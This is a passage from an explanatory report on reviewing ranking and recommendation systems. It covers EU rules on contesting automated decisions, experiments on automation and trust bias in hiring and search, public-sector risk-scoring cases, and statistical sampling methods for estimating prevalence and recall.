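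These disputes concerned restrictions that the companies had placed on particular people in addition to the normal ranking. Removal from search is also easy to demonstrate, because anyone can search for the person's name. Leerssen warns that demotion in recommendations is subtler by design and may be hard for users to prove. A post may have few views simply because it was unpopular.

A more basic problem arises when demotion and ordinary ranking feed into the same score. Post B from the earlier example scores 0.12 under X's August weights. Suppose a platform halves the score of any post that its software labels as a probable breach of the rules. The post drops to 0.06, and its author is entitled to reasons and to make a complaint. Now suppose the post has no label, but the model predicts a 0.14% chance that the user will mark it "not interested". At X's August weight of −43.2, this lowers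 the score by 0.0014 × 43.2, or about 0.06. The post again drops to about 0.06, but its author is entitled to neither. An author's third post on a page keeps only 43.75% of its score, which is a larger cut than the halving, and the platform doesn't have to explain that either.

In these examples, someone who could read the ranking rule could still tell the cases apart. The label applies a rule about content, whereas the other two reductions reflect predicted interest and a wish for variety. Predicted reports are harder to classify. Users often report a post because they think it breaks the rules, so a negative weight on predicted reports partly penalises suspected violations that the platform has not confirmed.

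The distinction becomes unworkable if the label is one of many inputs to a learned model, as the paid checkmark is on X. Article 17 arguably still applies, since it depends on the platform's grounds and does not mention the technique. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a platform could escape the duty by moving a penalty from a separate step into the model. But the platform could tell whether the label had affected a particular post only by running the ranking again without it. This makes Article 17 much less workable for what a model has learned than for measures the platform applies as a separate step.

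### Review of single decisions and of the system

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers systems that take *or support* decisions that significantly affect the people doing the work, including decisions about who gets which assignments. A company therefore cannot avoid it by having an employee click "approve", so much of the argument about the word "solely" does not arise.

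Under Article 11, a courier can ask for an explanation of a decision, speak to a contact person with the authority to discuss it, and request a review, which the company must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the company must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is no longer possible. Some self-employed people fall outside this article because they count as business users under the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which instead requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their rankings. The Commission wanted to repeal that regulation, but the April note from the Council of the EU proposes to keep its provision on ranking indefinitely.

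Article 10 requires the company to evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions taken or supported by its systems affect the people who work through it, including whether the company treats them equally. Workers' representatives must be involved. The evaluators need the competence and authority to override automated decisions, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. If they find a high risk of discrimination, the company must take the necessary steps, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close an account.

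The combination is sensible because each article covers something the other misses. One courier's complaint may reveal a wrong address in the data, while only a comparison across couriers could show that the system gives women fewer of the well-paid jobs. The minimum of one report every two years looks too low, though. If a dispatch system changes as often as X's weights, the report will mostly describe rules the company has already replaced.

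### The applicant in 40th place

Suppose 300 people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and the recruiter reads the first 20 files. The applicant in 40th place has a reasonable argument under Article 22, since nobody read the application and the effect was a rejection. If the argument succeeds and the employer can rely on an exception, the applicant can have a person review the case. The applicant can also ask how the software used their data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another case about credit scores, the EU Court of Justice held that the explanation must be intelligible and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that an organisation might explain how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

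A review could find a degree the software misread or a job it failed to count. It is less likely to show whether 40th was the right place, because that depends on the other applicants. The reviewer would have to read files 21 to 40, which takes 40 minutes at two minutes each. If all 280 unread applicants asked for a review, the recruiter would need more than nine hours, nearly as long as reading every file at the start would have taken. Few will ask, though, partly because most will never learn where they ranked.

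Winning a complaint may not help the applicant much either, because the employer may have filled the job by then. If the job is still open, moving the applicant into a shortlist of ten pushes out someone else who had no part in the complaint.

An individual review also doesn't detect a fault that affects many people slightly. If the highest-ranked woman in Singh and Joachims's example contested her place, a reviewer who accepted the scores would find that the software had sorted the scores correctly. The reviewer would find the same for the other two women, even though the women as a group received much less exposure than the men.

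## Can a person reading a ranked list find its mistakes?

The simplest form of oversight is to have a person read the list before the employer acts on it, rather than wait for a complaint afterward. Most employers seem to do this. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

Someone who reads a shortlist can catch a bad entry near the top but will miss a good one below the cut-off, because they never open it.

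### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose 500 people, 50 of them suitable, apply to an employer with many similar vacancies. Software ranks all the applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 40, which include 30 of the suitable ones.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40, which the recruiter reads | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| The rest, which nobody reads | 20 | 440 | 460 |
| All applicants | 50 | 450 | 500 |

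Suppose also that the recruiter never misjudges a file. They will remove the ten unsuitable applicants from the shortlist, but the 20 suitable people further down the ranking will still hear nothing. Search engineers measure these two kinds of mistake separately. *Precision* is the share of selected entries that are suitable, and *recall* is the share of all suitable entries that are selected. The recruiter has raised precision from 75% to 100%, but recall is still 60%.

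The recruiter also cannot tell that recall is 60%. The same 40 files could come from a pile with five other suitable applicants or from one with 200, and reading the 40 more carefully would not show which.

Finding suitable applicants takes much longer further down the list. At two minutes a file, a person can read the top 40 in 80 minutes and find a suitable applicant every 2 minutes and 40 seconds on average. Reading the other 460 would take more than 15 hours and turn up one every 46 minutes. An employer that already has 30 good candidates may reasonably decide not to read on, since the omissions do it little harm, but the 20 suitable applicants further down lose a chance of a job. If the software tends to miss the same sort of person, such as anyone with a gap in their career, that person may lose out at every employer that uses it.

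When a queue includes every entry, the person who eventually opens one that was ranked too low may notice that it should have come sooner. A shortlist leaves such entries out, so its readers never see them.

### Search results in the wrong order

The order of a list affects how reviewers judge the items in it. The best-known experiments on this used web search. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues gave students at Cornell University ten questions to answer with Google and tracked their eye movements. Some students saw Google's normal results. For others, the researchers secretly swapped the first two results or reversed the order of all ten.

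The students with reversed pages looked at more results, and the average position of the results they clicked was 4.03, compared with 2.66 for students with normal pages. This was a small adjustment. If they had clicked the same results as the other students, wherever those appeared, the average on a page of ten results would have been about 8.3. That figure is only a rough guide, because the order also influenced the students who saw normal pages. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected any manipulation.

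Comparing the top two results shows more clearly how much being listed first affects clicks. Judges who did not take part in the searches rated how promising each result looked. Across the normal and swapped pages, when the judges preferred the first result, students who clicked only one of the two chose the first 34 times and the second twice. When the judges preferred the second result, students still chose the first 15 times and the second nine times. Joachims and colleagues call this tendency to favor the first result *trust bias*.

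The groups were tiny, with usable eye-tracking data from six students who saw normal pages, five who saw swapped pages and five who saw reversed ones. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) describes a similar experiment with college students, but it shares five of its six authors with the earlier paper, so it should probably not count as independent evidence. It adds that students who saw results in a worse order examined them more closely but were still less successful.

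An independent team, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, later repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in April 2016 and got a more encouraging result, reported in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. On normal pages, Google's first result received about 80% of first clicks. On reversed pages, where it came last, about half the students still found and chose it. A result's relevance influenced clicks far more than its position did, although position mattered more for where people looked. Students took more care on reversed pages and so spent longer on them, 37.6 seconds compared with 16.5 on a normal page.

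The difference has several possible explanations. Most of the German students were studying library and information management or something similar, and may have had lessons in searching the web. They also rated the results themselves after each task, so their ratings may partly reflect what they had already chosen. Even so, the experiment suggests that an alert reader can often find a good entry at the bottom of a page of ten. In all these experiments, the good result was still on the page, so even a student with a reversed page was in a better position than a recruiter with 460 unread files.

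*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) distinguishes two possible reasons why people favour the top of a ranked list. They may stop at the first acceptable result to save effort, or they may treat a high rank as evidence that the source is trustworthy. More time would help with the first problem but less with the second, since a reviewer with plenty of time may still trust the ranking over their own judgment.

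### Choosing people from a list

Hiring is closer to the kind of ranking that Article 14 covers. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes*, asked 1,079 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to act as employers. Each chose four of ten candidates, in order of preference, for each of three jobs: shopping, staffing an event and helping someone move. The candidates' records came from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. About half the participants saw lists of seven men and three women, and the rest saw the lists with the genders swapped.

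The table below shows how often participants picked a woman first from the lists with three women. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own ranking, in which the women were mostly in the lower half. Others saw a random order, or a "fair" one that put the women second, fourth and sixth.

| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | "Fair" order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
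| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

All ten candidates fitted on one screen, so no one had to scroll to see the women. In one set of candidates, the person with the most completed jobs was a woman whom TaskRabbit ranked sixth. For the moving job, participants made a woman from this set their first choice 24.6% of the time in TaskRabbit's order and 44.3% in a random one, although the records were identical. (Only about 60 people saw each of these versions.)

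The order of the list mattered less when all four choices counted. For the moving job, women made up 23.3% of the choices under TaskRabbit's order and 27.3% under the random one. A reviewer who reads ten short profiles and keeps four seems to avoid much of the effect, at least if they then treat the four equally.

Calling all of this bias would be too harsh. The participants were not recruiters, and the instructions said that the software had analysed full résumés, which the participants could not see. Anyone who believed this had good reason to give weight to the order. Nobody knows which candidate would have done the job best, so the experiment shows that order changes people's choices, but not how often it makes them worse.

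Wilson and colleagues made the advice more explicit. They asked 528 online participants to read five résumés and choose three people to interview, with four minutes for each set. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth résumé had been written for a different job. In some rounds, participants also saw which candidates an AI system supposedly recommended. The researchers chose the recommendations themselves and made some racially biased.

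Without advice, participants favoured the White candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the other candidates. Another condition used a milder bias, modelled on how three real language models had ranked résumés. In that condition, the AI favoured White candidates for high-status jobs 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

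This is strong evidence of automation bias, but the experiment also made it easy to defer to the AI. The four candidates were equally good, so following the advice did not lower the quality of the selection and spared participants from having to break a tie. The AI also marked candidates as recommended rather than ranking them, though a cut-off in a ranked list in effect recommends everyone above it. Picking two qualified White men and one qualified Black man was not a wrong choice in itself. The fault appears only in the pattern over 1,526 sets of résumés, which no single participant saw. A recruiter reviewing their own work file by file would not see it either.

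The experiment also shows that people can miss obvious mistakes. In 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), participants picked the applicant whose résumé was for another job, even though the AI never recommended him. Wilson and colleagues took this as a sign of inattention and excluded those rounds. A recruiter whose job depends on the result might take more care, but may also be tired and have 40 files to read instead of five.

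Even experienced professionals can defer to a system that is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

Article 14 tries to counter automation bias by helping overseers stay aware of it, but the evidence that awareness helps is weak. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who called the AI's recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations by how fast people sort words and pictures, and which some employers use in bias training. Taking the test appeared to increase the selection of candidates who went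 against the stereotype by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider must make it possible for people to be aware of automation bias, although some causes of the bias lie in the organisation that uses the system. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether a recruiter gets four minutes or twenty to review five résumés.

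### Changing what the reviewer sees

If order and advice influence people this much, an organisation could change how and when the reviewer sees them. Some methods of doing this have much stronger evidence than others.

**Shuffling** has the most direct support, from the random lists in the TaskRabbit experiment. Joachims and colleagues also shuffled search results before asking judges to compare them, and when two judges both had a preference between a pair of results, they agreed 89.5% of the time. People can apparently judge quite consistently without a ranking to guide them. An employer could keep the software's top 40 but show them to the recruiter in random order. The recruiter would then have to read all 40, and would lose any useful information in the order. That seems reasonable for 40 files, which take 80 minutes to read, but having to read 500 would defeat the purpose of the software.

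Screen layout also affects which results people look at. In the Cornell experiment, only the first five or six results were usually visible without scrolling, and both views and clicks dropped sharply below that point. A recruitment screen that shows ten names at a time may create an unintended cut-off at ten. Sühr and colleagues fitted all their candidates on one page to avoid this problem, so order probably has a larger effect on a real site with many pages.

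**Hiding the scores** is harder to assess. A score of 0.87 can look more exact than it is, but a ranking without scores can make near ties look like real differences. In one of the TaskRabbit lists, the woman in fourth place scored 0.8485 and the man in fifth 0.8481, and the gap between first and tenth was only 0.035. A recruiter who saw those numbers might realise that the order meant very little. The EDPS wants systems to show operators the confidence level of an output and explain how it was produced. Wilson and colleagues note that explanations reduce over-reliance in some experiments but not in others. None of the hiring and search experiments above compared the same list with and without scores, so they give no reason to expect that hiding scores alone would solve the problem. Grouping near ties into bands might be better than either showing or hiding the scores.

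**Judging before seeing the ranking** means that the reviewer reads a file and records a view before seeing the software's assessment. Wilson and colleagues came close to testing this, because every participant did one round without advice before any round with it. But the later rounds used different résumés, and the advice swayed people anyway, so judging one set of applicants unaided evidently did not protect participants when they judged the next. Recording a view on the *same* file could still help, since the recruiter would then have an opinion to defend.

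Having recruiters mark files before they see the ranking would also produce a useful record. Suppose a recruiter marks 100 files this way, disagrees with the software about 30 of them, and changes their mind about 27 of those once the ranking appears. Either the software is very good or the recruiter is not exercising much judgement. A second recruiter who rereads those 27 files without seeing the ranking could help settle which is true.

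These three methods affect only the files the recruiter opens. To learn anything about the rest, the organisation has to add randomly chosen files from below the cutoff to those the recruiter opens.

In the example of 500 applicants, the lower 460 include 20 suitable people. Ten files drawn at random from that group would contain 0.43 suitable people on average. There is a 36% chance that at least one of the ten is suitable, so most of the time the recruiter would find nobody. If the random files replaced the last ten of the top 40, and those contained five suitable applicants, the employer would lose five suitable applicants and gain an average of 0.43. The recruiter should therefore read the random files in addition to the top 40, which would take another 20 minutes. Random files are a poor way to find candidates, but over many vacancies they could be used to estimate how many suitable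 applicants the software misses.

The recruiter should not know which files are the random ones, because someone who can see that an application ranked 380th will probably expect it to be bad. Mixing the ten extra files with the other 40 and shuffling the whole set would hide this. Shuffling would also prevent the extra files from always appearing first, where they would benefit from their position and lead the employer to overestimate what the software had missed. In the German experiment, nobody with a normal page clicked the results in the lower half, but some people clicked the same results when they appeared in the upper half of a reversed page.

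### When the ranking decides whom officials examine

Public authorities often use rankings to decide whom to investigate. A high position on such a list can harm a person, and the reviewer sees that person's case. This makes mistakes in individual cases easier to find, because an official can look at a family's papers and conclude that nothing is wrong.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the limits of checking a ranked list by hand. The Netherlands' tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit for the risk of being incorrect, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk, and the officials did not learn why an application had scored highly. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over the affair in January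 2021. The model was only one part of what went wrong. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* cites the case as an example of a system encoding bias and discrimination.

An official who checked one of these applications could correct the result for that family but could not see the families the model had not flagged. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch families and 1,000 others, and 5% of the applications in each group contain an error. The model gives nationality so much weight that officials check 100 of the Dutch families and 400 of the others. If officials make no mistakes, they will find about five errors among the Dutch families and 20 among the others. Anyone who looks only at the totals will think that the second group makes four times as many errors. Officials find errors in 5% of their checks in both groups, but an official who handles one file at a time has no reason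 to calculate that rate. Officials also investigate 380 families in the second group whose applications contain no errors, compared with 95 in the first, and 75 of the 100 errors go undetected.

The United Kingdom has a better-documented example of how an official's screen can favour one answer. The Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends people for particular decisions or enforcement action. After a year of freedom of information requests, the campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials that refer to recommendations about deportation, immigration bail conditions, and the scheme under which EU citizens can stay in the country. The tool uses data including people's health, vulnerabilities and detention.

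Officials can reject a recommendation, so the Home Office can say that a person decides. But officials have to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that this pushes them towards accepting, especially when they have targets to meet and a backlog of cases.

Suppose an official handles 40 recommendations a day and has doubts about ten of them. If acting on each doubt means writing an explanation that takes six minutes, acting on all ten adds an hour of work. An official who is only slightly unsure will therefore often let the recommendation stand.

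Asking officials to explain a rejection is reasonable, because explanations can expose an official who overrides the software out of prejudice and show developers where the tool goes wrong. The same reasons apply to acceptances. An official can also accept a recommendation out of prejudice, and developers need to know when a recommendation was right for reasons the tool did not use. The Home Office could ask for a short reason for every acceptance and rejection, or a full one in a random tenth of all cases, so that officials could not save time by agreeing.

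The most useful evidence would be how often officials reject IPIC's recommendations, but Privacy International's account gives no figure. A low rate could mean either that the tool is accurate or that officials have stopped thinking. The Home Office has kept parts of the documents secret because it says migrants could use the information to game the system. The ICO, the UK's information regulator, decided that the Home Office was entitled to withhold the passages that are still redacted. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) includes many of the training guides as annexes, so outsiders can still study what the Home Office teaches its staff.

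An earlier Home Office system sorted visa applications into risk levels before officials decided them. According to Privacy International, the system discriminated between nationalities, and the Home Office withdrew it in 2020 under threat of a lawsuit. An official who refused one applicant could judge whether the papers justified the refusal, but would have needed to compare many applications from different countries to see that the system was sending some nationalities for closer scrutiny than others. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* records that the department was using an interim tool to route applications at the time of the inspection.

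## What can checking a sample of outputs establish?

An organisation can estimate how often its software goes wrong overall by having people check a small number of outputs chosen at random, much as opinion pollsters do. Reading the top of a list, or one flagged file, doesn't reveal this rate. A random sample can show that about one impression in a thousand is faulty, but it identifies only the few faulty ones that somebody happened to check.

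### From a fault to an estimate

Suppose staff at the service in the earlier example, which has 10 million users and 500 million impressions a day, want to know what share of impressions are investment scams. They first have to define "investment scam" precisely enough for different people to apply the definition in the same way. For example, they have to decide whether a post that promotes a risky but lawful investment counts.

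They then choose a unit to count. Counting posts gives a post that nobody saw the same weight as one that a million people saw, so platforms usually count impressions. Facebook (2019) said it does so because online content causes harm by being seen. A fault's *prevalence* is the share of impressions, or of outputs, that have it.

Next, the staff draw impressions at random from the day's logs and label each one as a scam or not. The share of scams in the sample is their estimate. The number of labels they need is

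$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \cdot p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

where $p$ is the prevalence, which they have to guess beforehand, and $h$ is the margin of error they will accept. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that the true value falls within the margin for about 95 of every 100 samples drawn this way. If the prevalence is 0.1% and they want to know it to within a fifth of its value, $h$ is 0.0002 and $n$ is about 96,000. At ten seconds a label, 33 or 34 reviewers could do this in a day. Reading everything would take 174,000.

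The formula does not include the size of the service, so a service with ten times as many users would need no more labels. Rarer faults, though, take many more labels to measure with the same relative precision: about 9,500 for a fault that affects 1% of impressions and 960,000 for one that affects 0.01%.

Showing that a fault is not common takes far fewer checks. If 3,000 randomly chosen impressions contain no scams, the staff can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below about 0.1%. This is the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit at $3/n$ when $n$ checks find nothing. It works because, if the prevalence is $p$, the chance of drawing $n$ clean impressions is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.1% and $n$ is 3,000. A clean sample does not mean that the fault never happens, a point that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential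 sampling design* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 discussion. On this service, a prevalence just under 0.1% would still mean almost 500,000 scam impressions a day.

Finally, the staff need a threshold for action, preferably set before they see the result. Pinterest, an image-sharing service, estimates every day how many impressions go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alerts a member of staff when the weekly average moves by more than the smallest change the sample can reliably detect. For three of Pinterest's policies, samples of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day can detect a change of 5% to 6.5%. After an alert, staff run the labelling again on the same items, and experts examine those that affected the estimate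 most.

### Looking where faults are likely

Reviewers labelling a simple random sample spend nearly all their time on harmless items. *Stratified sampling* reduces that time by dividing impressions into groups by predicted risk, sampling the riskier groups more heavily, and weighting each group's result by its share of all impressions.

YouTube does this with five groups. Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to assess the method. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) works through a hypothetical day on which 0.2% of views break the rules and reviewers check 4,000 views.

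| Group | Share of all views | Views that break the rules | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 52.5% |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 20.7% |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 14.6% |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 6.4% |
| No score available | 4% | 0.25% | 5.9% |

A simple random sample would need nearly 7,000 views to be as precise as the stratified sample. Even the stratified estimate has a margin of error of about 0.11 percentage points, more than half of the 0.2% being measured, so one day's figure is very rough. YouTube publishes quarterly averages, which have a margin of about 0.01 points.

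Pinterest sets each post's chance of selection in proportion to its impressions multiplied by a model's risk score. To correct for the unequal chances, it gives a post that was ten times as likely to be drawn a tenth of the weight in the calculation. For the same number of labels, this method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by impressions alone.

Pinterest uses the risk score to choose which posts to review, not to judge whether they break the rules, so a poor score should make the estimate less precise but not push it consistently up or down. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a severe decline in the quality of the score widened the margin of error by 63% but left the average estimate within 0.3% of the true value. If the sampling relies too heavily on the score, however, a single violation among posts that looked safe has a large effect on the estimate. Pinterest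 also gives every post some chance of selection, including those with no score, because weighting cannot correct for posts that could never have been selected.

### Many impressions from one user

The formula for sample size assumes that each impression is independent of the others. In a feed they aren't, because a user who has seen one scam is probably more likely than average to see another. *Sampling by user*, where staff pick some users and label everything each of them saw, therefore gives less information than the number of labels suggests. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, devised for pupils in the same class but equally valid here:

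$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m-1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of impressions per user and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, ranging from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With 50 impressions per user and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 49 = 5.9. The variance of the estimate is 5.9 times what it would be with independent labels, so 96,000 labels give about as much precision as 16,000 independent ones.

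Staff can avoid the problem by taking one impression from each of 96,000 users, but then they cannot tell whether the same people see violations repeatedly. If the service shows 500,000 scams a day, it might show one each to 500,000 people, or 50 each to 10,000 people whose feeds contain nothing else. The prevalence is 0.1% either way. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring *user reach*, which is the share of the day's users who saw at least one violation. It would be 5% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Dobi and colleagues leave the details to future work because measuring user reach means sampling users first and then impressions within each user.

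Neither measure detects harm from repeated items that the rules allow, such as the dieting posts in the earlier example. To detect that harm, each unit sampled has to be one person's feed over a period, and checkers have to look for a fault such as "more than 100 dieting posts in a month". A user who sees 50 items a day sees 1,500 in a month, so checking 300 one-month histories means looking at 450,000 items, which takes about 156 working days at ten seconds each. If none of the histories had the fault, the rule of three would put its rate below 1% of users, which could still be nearly 100,000 people on this service. It would be more practical for software to label each item's topic and do the counting, while people check a sample of the labels.

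### What the platforms' figures measure

Several large platforms publish prevalence figures. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reports that 0.16–0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 went to videos that broke the platform's rules, down by more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a rate of about 0.01% for Snapchat in the second half of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives separate figures for each type of content. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, for example, was 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026.

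Each company measures against its own rules, so these numbers do not show which platform is safest. YouTube's rate leaves out spam, as Google's *Transparency Report* explains, while Snap's includes it. The rules also change. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which raised its rate slightly, even if viewers were watching the same videos as before.

The result also depends on how reviewers apply the rules. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives largely the same explanation for several earlier rises. In these cases, the change in labelling raised the figure by around half, far more than the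 width of the published ranges. A margin of error covers only the chance variation from sampling, so a larger sample would not have removed this effect.

This makes one recent improvement hard to interpret. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits *large language models* (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with catching more violations. But Meta had announced in March that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence, so some of the fall could come from the new measurement. Labelling the same impressions with both the old and new methods would show how much.

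Some faults are also hard for an outside labeller to recognise. An insult between friends may look the same as bullying, and according to *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* (Engadget), Meta's first bullying figures left out cases it can identify only if the user reports them. Platforms define the faults and label the samples themselves, so outsiders have to trust them on much of this unless they have the access of an independent auditor under the Digital Services Act.

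### Rare and unexpected faults

Sampling works worst for rare faults, which may be the ones people fear most. Snap puts the prevalence of what it calls severe harms at 0.0003%, or three views in a million. Estimating a rate that low to within a fifth of its true value would take about 32 million labels with simple random sampling.

Facebook's researchers had to estimate the prevalence of violations that make up between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 items. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) explains that the company could label only about 1,000 items a day for most policies, and on many days found no violations. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, a simple random sample of 30,000 items, about a month's worth of labels, would have a 74% chance of containing none. The company therefore reported an upper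 limit on prevalence, calculated partly from the scores of its detection software. This is more honest than reporting zero, but the limit depends heavily on how many items the company labels, so extra labels could lower it even if the content stayed the same.

Sampling is a poor way to find livestreamed attacks or material that sexually exploits children. A platform has to act on even one case, so it needs user reports and targeted searches. Sampling may show whether these methods are missing many cases.

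All of these estimates also assume that somebody has already thought of the fault. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with types of failure that have not yet appeared in testing, using the number of types that testers have seen exactly once. If 3,000 checks turn up six types of fault once each, a standard estimate of the chance that the next check reveals a new type is 6 in 3,000, or 0.2%. If every known type has turned up many times, there are probably few common ones left to find. This works only if labellers can write down anything that looks wrong, because a form with only a box for scams will not reveal new types.

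### Sampling what the ranking left out

A prevalence figure covers only what the system showed. To find out what a ranking wrongly left out, someone has to sample the rejected items, as lawyers routinely do.

In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers read from the top and stop at some point. The documents they read are a shortlist in the sense used earlier. Courts have accepted such software where lawyers check it by sampling the documents nobody reviewed. The share of those unreviewed documents that are relevant is called *elusion*.

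Suppose lawyers have found 1,600 relevant documents and discarded 100,000 others. They read 1,500 of the discarded ones, chosen at random, and find six that are relevant. Elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is therefore about 0.4%, so they missed about 400 documents. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that they found, is about 1,600 / 2,000 = 80%.

That 80% depends on six documents. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 150 to 870, so recall could be anything from 65% to 92%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that vendors and commentators greatly exaggerate how precise such estimates are. Part of the confusion seems to come from a popular sample size. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage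 points. Two points sounds precise, but two per cent of 100,000 documents is 2,000, more than the lawyers in this example found. (The two points are a worst case. With elusion at 0.4%, the margin would be about 250 documents.)

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* also argues that recall should cover the whole search, including any keyword filter applied before the ranking. If a filter had removed another 300 relevant documents, true recall in the example would be 1,600 / 2,300, or about 70%. The same applies to any ranking built in stages. A test of Kuaishou's final ranking model would miss any good videos that the first model had filtered out.

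Another mistake is to repeat the test until it succeeds. In one common procedure, lawyers stop if a sample of discarded documents contains nothing relevant, and otherwise continue the review and test again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this favours stopping when the sample happens to look better than the discarded documents as a whole. If 0.1% of the discarded documents are relevant at every test, a sample of 1,500 has a 22% chance of containing none of them, but the chance that at least one of five such samples contains none is 72%. A company that keeps adjusting its ranking rule until a sample passes has the same problem, and should confirm the result with a new sample.

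Employers could use the lawyers' method with little change. Suppose the recruiter in the earlier example, who found 30 suitable people in the top 40 of 500 applications, also read ten random files from below the cut-off. If the employer did this for 100 similar vacancies, it would have 1,000 random files, about 43 from suitable people. It could then estimate that the software had missed 2,000 suitable applicants, give or take 600, and that recall was between about 54% and 68%. The reading would take 33 hours, spread over the 100 vacancies. Most of the people already missed would not benefit, but the employer would learn that its cut-off was too high or its software too crude.

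Platforms do something similar for posts they remove. Meta reports that at the end of June 2026, around 91% of removals on Facebook and around 92% on Instagram were correct. These figures cover only removed posts, not posts that the ranking put too low for anyone to see.

### When a sample reverses the result

Search companies have long compared versions of a ranking by paying people to rate how well each result answers a query. A random sample of queries is sound for this purpose. Developers of recommender systems sometimes use a different kind of sample, which works much worse.

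To test a recommender, a developer can hide an item that a user is known to have liked and see how high the system ranks it. Ranking it against a whole catalogue takes a lot of computing, so many developers have ranked it against a small random set, such as 100 other items. According to *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022), Krichene and Rendle showed in 2020 that most of the usual measures become inconsistent when calculated this way, so the worse of two systems can get the higher score.

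Testing systems on a random sample of the catalogue can reverse their order. For example, two systems might rank a catalogue of 10,000 items for a page with room for ten. System A ranks the hidden item fifth for 20% of users and around 5,000th for the rest, so a fifth of users would see it. System B ranks it 100th for everyone, so nobody would see it. Suppose the test ranks the item against only 100 random others. About 1% of the catalogue beats it under B, so on average one of the 100 does. B therefore puts it in the top ten almost every time and scores nearly 100%, while A still scores only 20%.

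The test fails because it removes most of the items competing for the top places, and that competition is what matters in a ranking. Experiments in *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) confirm that the shortcut changes which systems come out ahead, and that larger samples of items agree better with the full test. Even the best statistical corrections may not give accurate results, according to *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*. An overseer reading a report on a ranking system should therefore ask what was sampled. A random sample of users is fine if the system ranks the full catalogue for each of them.

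### Language models as labellers

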